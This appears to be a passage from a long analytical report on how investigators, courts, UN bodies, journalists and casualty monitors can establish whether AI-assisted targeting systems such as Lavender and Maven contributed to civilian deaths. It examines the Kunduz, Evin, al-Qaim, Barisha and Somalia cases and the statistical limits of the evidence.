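The main new safeguard is a November 2024 ministry directive on dependable AI. It requires the parts of the department that use AI to appoint a senior officer responsible for it and to assess each system's risks. An auditor could learn from those assessments what the ministry knew about a system's weaknesses before anyone used it. But the directive is an internal rule, so a parliamentary committee would have to ask the ministry for the targeting web's assessment.

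## What does international law require, and what can international investigators find?

International law requires a state to investigate suspected war crimes by its own forces. Outside investigators, most of whom work for the United Nations, can also examine a strike without the attacker's permission, but they usually don't have access to the attacker's records.

### When must a state investigate?

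The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to investigate and prosecute the gravest violations in wars between states, such as the wilful killing of people the conventions protect. Customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a particular treaty, extends this duty to other war crimes and to civil wars. The duty does not require an investigation of every civilian death. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom stressed this when they intervened in *Hanan v. Germany*, a case the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021 about a German-ordered air strike. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces much of the judgment and of the governments' arguments.

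This limit matters for AI because most war crimes require intent. A commander who knowingly bombs a school has probably committed a war crime, but one who bombs it because software labelled it a barracks probably has not, even if nobody checked the label. An army could therefore call the strike an honest mistake and conclude that there is no crime to investigate, without finding out whether that was true.

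*Investigating Violations of International Law in Armed Conflict*, an academic survey of state practice, points out that the law of armed conflict and human rights law both lack detail on how to investigate. In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research centre, published non-binding guidelines that partly address this gap. The guidelines separate criminal investigations, for suspected war crimes, from administrative ones, for other possible violations. An administrative investigation could examine an outdated database or a badly tested model without first naming a suspect.

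Israel's Supreme Court set a lower threshold in 2006, when it ruled on the targeted killing of suspected militants. According to extracts from the judgment published by the ICRC, the army must thoroughly verify information about a person's identity and activity before it attacks. Afterwards, an independent investigation must examine how precisely the army identified its target, even if nobody suspects a crime. This requirement suits AI targeting well, because a system like Lavender might misidentify a person. But the court was ruling on attacks against civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities, so the requirement doesn't obviously cover a strike on a building.

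An Israeli commission investigated, in roughly this way, the 2002 bombing in Gaza City that killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and at least 13 civilians. It reported in 2011 that faulty intelligence had led planners to underestimate the danger to civilians, and it found no suspicion of a crime. Two of its three members were former security officials. The report came almost nine years after the strike, and after a similar delay an investigator would be unlikely to find the original version of an AI model to rerun.

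### How independent must the investigator be?

The European case began in September 2009, when Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank. A German officer, whom the court calls Colonel K., watched video from aircraft. His staff called an informant at least seven times, and the informant said only insurgents were there. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. The colonel refused and ordered the pilots to drop two 500-pound bombs. Villagers had come to collect fuel, and the dead included two boys aged 12 and 8, sons of a man named Abdul Hanan.

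Soldiers from the colonel's own base were the first German investigators to reach the site, and by then the bodies were gone. The colonel took part in some of the interviews over the next two days. Germany's federal prosecutor later closed the criminal case after concluding that the colonel believed no civilians were present. Hanan complained to the European court that the investigation was inadequate.

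Under the court's human rights standard, investigators should have no hierarchical or institutional connection with the people implicated and must also be independent in practice. The family must have enough access to the investigation to protect its legitimate interests. The public must be able to scrutinise the investigation to some degree, but a state does not automatically have to disclose sensitive material.

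The law of armed conflict is less demanding, because it makes commanders themselves responsible for stopping and punishing violations. France and Britain argued that human rights law should not bar commanders from investigations. The court partly agreed. It accepted the work of military police under the overall command of the German contingent, but held that Colonel K. should not have been involved in investigating his own responsibility.

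Even so, the court found that Germany had met its obligations. The prosecutor was a civilian and could rely on recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and thermal images from their aircraft, which the colonel had no chance to alter. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls this part of the ruling unconvincing. One weakness is that the recordings covered the pilots, while the colonel's belief depended largely on the informant. A captain was the only member of the command centre's team who had been present when the informant's messages came through, so the prosecutor had to rely on his testimony. If software had taken the informant's place, a log could have preserved exactly the information the colonel received from it.

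The German parliament held its own inquiry into the strike and reached a different conclusion. It found that the colonel had made procedural mistakes, had broken some of NATO's rules of engagement, and should not have ordered the attack, although it considered his decision understandable. The prosecutor had treated the rules of engagement as irrelevant to criminal liability. The two conclusions are compatible because parliament was examining whether the colonel had followed his orders, not whether he had committed a crime. In an AI case, a prosecutor who only needs to know whether an officer believed the software would have little reason to measure how often it is wrong.

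AI also means that an investigator should be independent of more people. Besides the officer who approved a strike, they might include the general who introduced the system, the staff who set its confidence thresholds and the officials who accepted its test results. Military police could be independent of the officer and still answer to the general. The European court says an investigation should be broad enough to cover the planning and control of an operation where necessary, which seems to include the work of at least some of these people.

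The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain, Germany and most other European members of NATO, but it does not bind the United States or Israel. The court's reasoning in Hanan's case also depended on the fact that Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops and already had a duty to investigate. A European government that used Maven in a similar operation might have to defend its investigation before the court. The United States would still have to investigate a suspected war crime, but a victim's family could not ask the European court to decide whether the American investigators were independent enough.

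### Legal reviews of new weapons

States are also supposed to check whether a weapon is lawful before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's members to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers do this review, usually in the defence ministry with help from technical staff. The United States never joined the protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

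No international body checks these reviews, and states have no duty to publish them. States rarely do so, because a review may describe what a weapon can do and where it fails. A review is also legal advice, and a government may fear that a victim's lawyers would quote any doubts it contains.

It is unclear whether decision-support systems need a review. The argument against review is that a ranked list of targets does not itself injure anyone, and armies have used maps and databases for decades without treating them as weapons. The argument for review is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that helps choose whom to attack is part of how a force fights. The case for review is stronger for a tool that nominates targets than for one that calculates fuel needs. But each state interprets the duty for itself, so a government that decides these systems are not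 covered can skip the review without any outsider knowing.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Article 36 reviews as an important way to find out how a system will behave. It warns that lawyers cannot do this properly when armies adopt systems faster than they can test them. Updates cause another problem, because Article 36 applies to new weapons and doesn't specify how much a model has to change before it counts as new.

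An outsider who obtained a review would learn something about the system's reliability, because the review should record the system's tests, intended uses and known limits.

### Investigating without the attacker's help

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, after the government violently suppressed protests. The mission later also examined the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes the mission's working conditions. Iran has never let the investigators into the country. They sent the Iranian government 44 requests for information and received 12 replies, none with the underlying records they had asked for. Israel did not answer the one request they sent it. A UN hiring freeze kept the mission's staff at no more than 60 percent of its intended size,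 and at about 20 percent for several months.

Investigators in this position combine several kinds of evidence:

- Witnesses can establish when an attack happened, who was there and what the building was used for. The mission interviewed people both inside and outside Iran.
- Satellite images from before and after an attack show which buildings it damaged. They may also show military vehicles or fortifications, or the lack of them.
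- Weapon remains, or good photographs of them, can identify a munition and narrow down which armed forces could have fired it.
- Military and forensic specialists can judge whether the damage fits the suspected weapon and the witnesses' accounts.

Cases are strongest when independent sources agree. If a witness describes two explosions at noon and a satellite image taken that afternoon shows two new craters, each makes the other more credible.

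The mission applies the usual UN standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". The evidence must persuade an ordinarily careful person that something happened, even if other explanations remain possible. This is well below the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard of a criminal trial. The lower standard makes sense for a body that cannot compel testimony or send anyone to prison. Its findings can justify a criminal investigation, which may uncover evidence that leads to a different conclusion.

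### The strike on Evin prison

Israel bombed the Evin prison compound in Tehran at about noon on 23 June 2025, during visiting hours. The attack severely damaged the visitation hall, a medical centre, the prosecutor's office and prison wards. Iran put the death toll at 79 or 80. A group that documents civilian casualties independently confirmed 73 civilian deaths and estimated seven more.

The mission concluded that Israel had committed the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object. Its reasoning can be set out in four steps:

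1. Israeli officials had claimed responsibility, so the investigators did not need to prove who carried out the attack.
2. A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The mission found no information that the compound met these conditions, and no sign of soldiers, weapons or military installations in or near it.
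3. Israeli officials said they had targeted Iran's "suppression bodies" and that intelligence operations against Israel were taking place inside the prison. They offered no evidence, and Israel did not reply when the mission asked about the strikes.
4. The compound was therefore a civilian object, and Israel had attacked it on purpose.

The second step is the most open to challenge. The investigators could not enter the prison or read Israel's target record, so they could hardly rule out a hidden intelligence office. But Israel was in the best position to show that one existed, and it had several months to do so before the mission reported. The mission also criticized Iran, which had kept some detainees locked in their cells during the strikes.

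The mission could find intent because nobody disputed that Evin was a prison. It did not have to ask whether an analyst had misread an image or a model had mislabelled a building. It did not discuss AI, and its conclusion would be the same whether a general or software had first proposed the target. The same reasoning would not work against an attacker who denied responsibility or claimed to have thought the prison was a barracks. For the Minab strike, the mission's report gave only the reported facts and made no legal finding.

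### Can outsiders prove that nobody checked?

Many disputes about AI targeting concern suspected mistakes rather than deliberate attacks on known civilian sites. In such cases, the relevant duty is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An outsider can sometimes show that a force failed to do this. Suppose an attacker had six months to plan a strike on a clinic that had been listed in a public directory for five years, and commercial satellite images showed ambulances there. A serious check would very likely have found some of this evidence, so the outsider can reasonably infer that the attacker did not carry one out.

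For a target found an hour before the strike, the inference is much weaker. The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time, and an outsider may not know what they tried. Before the Kunduz strike, the colonel's staff called repeatedly to ask about civilians, and the informant's answer was wrong. Someone who knew only that villagers had died beside the tankers might have concluded that nobody had asked. It is fair to question whether those calls were enough, but that is a separate issue from whether anyone checked.

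Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to excuse missing checks by citing time pressure it created by choosing a faster AI-enabled method. If courts accepted this, an outsider could rebut the excuse by showing that the attack could have waited. Public evidence might be enough to show this, for instance if the target was a building and so could not move. Showing that the software caused the hurry would still require internal records.

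The software's role is harder to establish, because the damage looks the same whether software or a person chose the target. The strike itself reveals little unless investigators know how often software and people each mistake clinics for targets. If investigators start with a 50 percent chance that software nominated the clinic, and software makes this mistake twice as often as people do, the strike raises that chance to 67 percent. If the error rates are equal, the chance stays at 50 percent, and if software makes the mistake half as often, it falls to 33 percent. Armed forces don't publish these error rates, so outsiders don't know which case applies.

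Investigators could learn more from many strikes than from one. If wrong identifications became much more common in the week after a software update, they would have good reason to suspect the update. But they would need to know the date of the update and rule out other changes that week, such as looser rules of engagement.

A state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its forces whatever tools they used, so a family seeking an acknowledgement or compensation from the state should not have to prove that AI was involved. AI's involvement can matter to an individual officer's guilt, however, because guilt depends on what the officer knew and believed, and the software's output may be the main reason for that belief.

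### UN bodies on AI in Gaza

The Human Rights Council also has a commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory and Israel. It applies the same standard of proof as the mission on Iran and, like that mission, works largely without official cooperation. For its report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) on attacks on schools and religious and cultural sites, the commission asked Israel for information and access and the State of Palestine for information, but neither replied.

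In June 2026 the commission found "on reasonable grounds" that Israeli forces had intentionally directed lethal force against children, according to The Wire. UN News (2026) reported that the commission counted 20,000 children killed and 44,000 injured since 7 October 2023. The finding of intent, like the finding on Evin, does not depend on which software the forces used.

In April 2024 several special rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, condemned Israel's reported use of Lavender and of Gospel, a system that proposes buildings as targets. Their main qualification was that they were responding to press reports that had yet to be proven. OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024) summarises the statement but omits this qualification.

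In November 2024, the UN Special Committee on Israeli practices, a panel of three member states, expressed concern that AI had "purportedly" sped up decisions until soldiers were "reportedly" authorising strikes within seconds (quoted in the blog Informed Comment, 2024). It added that tracking targets to their homes and striking at night would have disproportionately increased civilian casualties.

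The committee was right to hedge, because the accounts of approvals within seconds came from Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers who had spoken to journalists, and the committee had no logs to compare them with. The Israeli military says that its systems assist analysts, who must examine each target independently.

Even if the soldiers' accounts are accurate, they do not show how many deaths were due to AI. Commanders decided to strike people at home at night and how many civilian deaths to tolerate. Both decisions could have raised the death toll even if people had drawn up the target list by hand, and software could have made the effect larger by supplying many more names. The UN statements are a good reason to investigate these systems, but investigators would need the target records and the rules that applied at the time to separate the effect of the software from that of the commanders'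 decisions.

### What the International Criminal Court could add

The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. Unlike a UN mission, it can request documents from its member states, which have a legal duty to cooperate. It can also protect witnesses, which might persuade a soldier or an engineer to explain how staff really used a system.

The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined it in 2015. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister. Israel, Iran and the United States are not members. The court would therefore normally have no jurisdiction over an American strike in Iran, unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

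The International Criminal Court requires stronger evidence as a case advances. Judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds before they send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. Press reports about an AI system might help a prosecutor decide where to look, but a conviction that depended on the system's output would need much better evidence of what that output was.

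States can still withhold that evidence. Under Article 72 of the court's statute, a government can object that disclosure would harm its national security. It must then seek a compromise with the court, such as a summary, a redacted document or a closed hearing. If it still refuses a request for cooperation, the judges can report it to the other member states or, in some cases, to the Security Council, but they can't search its defence ministry. They may also draw conclusions about the disputed fact, though they would have to be careful about drawing them against an officer who doesn't control what the government releases.

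If another government, such as an ally, gave a member state a document in confidence, Article 73 also requires the member state to seek that government's consent before giving the document to the court. The Netherlands, for example, might be willing to share its records on the Hawija strike, but the United States might refuse to release the American intelligence in them.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

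In June 2026 governments met in Geneva with companies, researchers and campaigners for informal exchanges on military AI, as the UN General Assembly had requested. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards are in place, and to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. It also asked them to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews, auditing and reviews after attacks.

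Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, had made similar demands in March. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to halt AI target recommendations for now and to be open about the targeting functions they use and any resulting harm. They described international discussions until then as "broadly permissive".

Governments have so far preferred voluntary commitments. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It states that military AI should be transparent and auditable, but only to each state's own "relevant defense personnel". That wording might cover an inspector general's staff but would not cover a UN investigator. Human Rights Watch objects that declarations about "responsible" AI are too vague and can obscure duties that states already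 have.

Some governments also say that AI could protect civilians better. Guyot and Moyes reply that in practice it has led to more attacks, with little human evaluation of them. Published error rates would help settle the disagreement.

A moratorium would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether software nominated a target. A government could promise to stop using such software and continue unnoticed for years. A government's public disclosures are easier to check, because a leaked log, a contract or an officer's testimony can contradict them.

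## How have journalists and casualty monitors tested claims about AI targeting?

Journalists and casualty monitors (organisations that record who died in each strike) have tested claims about AI targeting by interviewing insiders, matching official admissions to individual deaths, reconstructing strikes years later, and comparing civilian deaths before and after a military began using AI. They use these methods because they can't compel anyone to testify or hand over system logs.

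### Six officers on Lavender

The most detailed insider account of an AI targeting system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language news site Local Call. It draws on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Staff chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B., a senior officer, said this was the peak, because the total changed whenever the threshold did.

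About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and concluded that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. B. would spend about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since the military wings have no female members, so this check could catch women marked in error but not men. At 20 seconds a name, five people could check all 37,000 names in a 41-hour week.

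The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. In a Washington Post article carried by the NZ Herald, it also said its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate.

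Much of the denial is compatible with what the officers described. A database can contain scores, and a list of candidates is not a list of confirmed operatives. The officers described their actual practice, which can differ from what the directives tell analysts to do. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

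The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. The journalists obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021. He also said people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a system before the war, but it can't show how carefully officers checked its output in October 2023.

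### How far can outsiders trust the officers?

The IDF (2024) later objected that media reports about Lavender relied on unidentified sources. The objection is fair, but soldiers who disclose classified methods risk prosecution, so anonymous testimony may be the only kind available. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts. The Guardian published its own article on Lavender, but it drew on the same six people and so did not independently confirm the claims. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems.

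Some of the testimony is more credible because it reflects badly on the person who gave it. One officer admitted adding about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Others defended the software, including B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Officers who had agreed on a story to discredit the army would probably have left out any defense of the software.

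The officers also disagreed about timing. The army gave Lavender sweeping approval about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both are right, the army approved the lists just as the bombing they were meant to support was ending. Another officer remembered a later expansion, when ground troops entered Gaza and the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. The officers' memories therefore can't establish how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by Israeli forces, or how many were attacked because of Lavender. Dated target records would settle both questions.

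Casualty figures fit the officers' statement that the army systematically bombed suspected militants at home. According to the UN figures that the journalists used, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. The figures don't show whether software or people chose the targets.

Insider testimony has the same strengths and limits in other reporting. The outlets later used it to report on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services, and Bloomberg interviewed officials for its account of the Minab school strike.

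### What did "90 percent accurate" mean?

If the army checked 300 names and found 10 percent of them wrong, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent. On a list of 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. A sample of 600 would narrow the range to between 2,800 and 4,600. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the people on the list it attacked, so these figures are not estimates of deaths.

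The range also assumes that the army correctly judged each name in the sample. Its staff were checking whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which both governed Gaza and fought Israel. One of the officers asked whether this included former members or people who helped Hamas without a salary. The IDF's reply to The Guardian gives a narrower legal test, under which members of an organised armed group and direct participants in hostilities are lawful targets. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without meeting either condition.

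Suppose that 270 of the 300 names passed the army's check, but 30 of those belonged to civil defence workers and other people outside the military wing. Counting only members of the military wing as correct, the system would be 80 percent accurate, and about 7,400 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they had included civil defence workers in the training data and used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the checkers used the same loose definition, the check could not have revealed the problem. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, similarly said in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that the real margin of error could be much larger than 10 percent, depending on how Israel classifies people as militants.

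Lavender's error rate can also change with the score threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. If, for example, Lavender was right about 90 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people but only 70 percent of the next 17,000, then 7,100 of the 37,000 names would be wrong, or 19 percent. A check on people above the original threshold would have missed most of those errors.

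Even a correct name could lead the army to the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home. An auditor who checked only the names would record some of these cases as successes. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

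A target list without errors would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths the officers described. Two officers said commanders had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Three said the army used unguided bombs on these targets to save more expensive bombs.

### How Airwars records a death

Airwars instead starts with the people harmed. Its researchers open a file for each reported incident and collect whatever local residents, news media, officials and armed groups have published about it. For the US strike on al-Qaim, in western Iraq, on 3 February 2024, Airwars gathered 34 sources, including condolence messages on Facebook, a militia's casualty figures and a Central Command press release. Its researchers also spoke directly to some sources.

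Because sources often give different numbers, Airwars records a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths. In al-Qaim, most sources described Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the 20-year-old student, as a civilian, but one Facebook post listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars included him only in the maximum. The Pentagon later accepted that he was a civilian and that it had killed him. The minimum can therefore leave out real civilian deaths.

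Airwars also grades each incident. An incident is "confirmed" when an armed force accepts responsibility for harming civilians. Another grade covers cases in which two or more credible sources report harm and Airwars considers it likely or confirmed that a particular force was active nearby. An incident is "contested" when people make competing claims about who was responsible. Airwars (2018) gave this grade to an alleged American drone strike in El Adde, Somalia, that reportedly wounded a woman and several children.

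Grading helps readers separate strong cases from weak ones, but it can't account for deaths that nobody reported. A village with poor phone coverage, or where an armed group controls what people post, will probably produce fewer sources than a town like al-Qaim. Official counts don't fill this gap. In Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American forces had killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the United States had confirmed five.

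Airwars' files cover the victims, the weapon and the likely attacker, but usually not how the attacker chose the target. To connect a death with AI, Airwars needs someone from the military or its suppliers to provide that information.

### Matching an admission to a death

In al-Rawi's case, a military official had already provided it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) came out of a joint investigation that put together four pieces of evidence:

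1. Later in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. The command had announced more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.
2. In December 2024 the US-led coalition reported that two civilians had "more likely than not" died in the strikes. Its entry covered al-Qaim and a town in Syria together, so readers could not tell who had died where.
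3. In July 2025 a Pentagon report confirmed the death of one man and said that officials had contacted his family.
4. Airwars traced al-Rawi's family online. They had a condolence letter from the Pentagon, dated 29 January 2025, which named him.

The letter linked the official admission to al-Rawi, and Moore's statement linked that night's strikes to Maven. The reporters then asked Central Command whether AI had caused the mistake. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

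Both answers could be true if the investigators had no records that would have shown AI's involvement, but then their failure to find any indication of AI is very weak evidence that it wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. The command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm.

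Jessica Dorsey, who studies the law of AI warfare at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implied the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. Her inference may go too far, since the command could have a full target record that doesn't identify which material came from software.

The evidence for AI's involvement is good but not conclusive. Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find "where there might be threats", which doesn't establish that it found every target. The missile that killed al-Rawi hit a parked car a few metres from him. The command had announced strikes on headquarters, weapons stores and supply sites, and an American official separately mentioned a small number of dynamic targets that appeared as the mission began. If the car was one of these dynamic targets, staff may have found it differently from the rest.

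Even if Maven did identify the car, it may have done so correctly. Al-Rawi was a bystander who had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead. His death might then have resulted from a poor estimate of who was nearby, or from a risk that commanders had accepted. The reporters obtained no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

Airwars put a question mark in the headline of its investigation, but later accounts have been less careful. Prospect wrote that the investigation had "confirmed" that the strike used AI targeting. Airwars had confirmed only that the United States acknowledged killing al-Rawi and that an official had credited AI with helping to find targets that night.

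### Barisha, seven years later

Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*, published in 2026, revealed that Maven had played a part in a strike in October 2019. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, American forces attacked a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a farm worker, survived but lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. NPR interviewed him within weeks, so his account and his friends' names were public years before Maven's part in the strike was.

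Manson learned about it from the military side. *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026) describes Manson's book as reportage based on extensive interviews, mainly about the years 2016 to 2021 and the team around Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven. In the investigation for Airwars, Shabibi compared Manson's findings with Barakat's testimony. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound, which may explain why the human observers missed the vehicle that Maven detected.

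This reconstruction shows more about AI's influence than the al-Rawi investigation could, because the attack very probably depended on the detection. However, it assumes that the vehicle in Manson's account was Barakat's. The time and place make that likely, but nobody has published a log or video that would prove it.

The case also shows why error rates can mislead. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of the model would have scored this as a success. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake came when somebody decided that the people inside were a threat. Shabibi's account goes directly from the detection to the commander's order, so it is unclear what anyone did in between to identify them.

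When journalists reconstruct events years later, people who have left their posts can speak more freely. Cukor, for example, is no longer in the military. But people who built a tool are more likely to remember the time it found something everyone else had missed than its many false alarms, so the cases that reach a book this way are a poor guide to how the system usually performed.

When the military rejected Barakat's claim, the delay meant that neither he nor NPR knew Maven had been running, so they couldn't ask the reviewers what it had detected. The Pentagon could answer that question now by releasing its second review, if the reviewers examined the software.

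### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Manson also reported that in December 2017 Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Airwars and The Intercept used that date to try a different method, comparing the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Shabibi (2026) presented the comparison in November in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per 100 strikes, which are calculated from those figures.

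| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

According to *Back Again* (2023), a paper on the air campaign in Somalia, Airwars gets its data on the country from American and Somali news media, US military statements, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Amnesty International, freedom of information requests and Somali social media.

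Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and 19 came from a higher average death toll per strike. A few unusually deadly strikes could account for those 19.

The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153. Chance could explain this increase of about six percentage points, because the margin of error is around 11 points even if one treats the strikes as a random sample. The number of strikes rose by much too much for chance to explain, so the important question is whether Maven caused that rise.

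### Was it Maven or the new rules?

Maven could have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But President Trump had already loosened the rules for Somalia. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 he designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Before then, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States. Under the new rules, forces could attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government, with less vetting by other agencies, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The Pentagon also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes, according to Oladipo's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (2026).

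One would expect these changes to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths even without new software. General Thomas Waldhauser, who then led US Africa Command, said the looser rules let his forces pursue targets more quickly, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. An insider told the same publication that there had been "almost no quality control" in vetting strikes. He said a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, but the military required less in Africa.

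The timing also suggests that the new rules were the cause. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports Amnesty's finding that American strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's total. The "before" period in the Somalia study therefore combines over a year under the old rules with about eight months under the new ones. Comparing those eight months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer, but would leave few strikes in the first group.

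Maven's arrival at the base also does not prove that staff relied on it. Its early accuracy in Somalia was poor, so analysts may well have ignored it for months. Some of the 153 strikes presumably did not involve Maven, and including those strikes would make any effect it had on how deadly strikes were look smaller.

Reporting on the strikes also changed. Amnesty investigated five strikes from 2017 and 2018 in depth and alleged that they had killed 14 civilians. If researchers examined later strikes more closely than earlier ones, recorded deaths could rise even if actual deaths per strike did not. It is also hard to tell which strikes were American, because other forces bomb Somalia too. Horn Diplomat reported on a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which were "US supported". Errors in identifying American strikes would affect both sides of the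 comparison, though not necessarily equally.

The Intercept acknowledged most of these difficulties. It listed the looser rules, the delegation of approvals and the wider use of private contractors as other causes. It also considered it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The order of events in the headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it as a claim about cause.

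The study is more useful for testing the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian harm, one might expect deaths per strike to have fallen, and they did not. But the new rules could have hidden an improvement, so finding no evidence of reduced harm doesn't prove that Maven reduced none. Cullen observes that Maven's developers mostly wanted to save soldiers' lives and don't seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

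### What would settle the question?

A better comparison would take strikes from the same months, under the same rules, and separate those that used Maven from those that did not. Only the military could supply a list of which strikes used it. Even then, an analyst would need roughly 600 strikes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from 14 to 20 percent. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 130 in each group. The United States had declared only 302 actions in Somalia in almost 19 years when Airwars estimated civilian deaths there, so the data might have been enough to reveal a large increase but not a moderate one.

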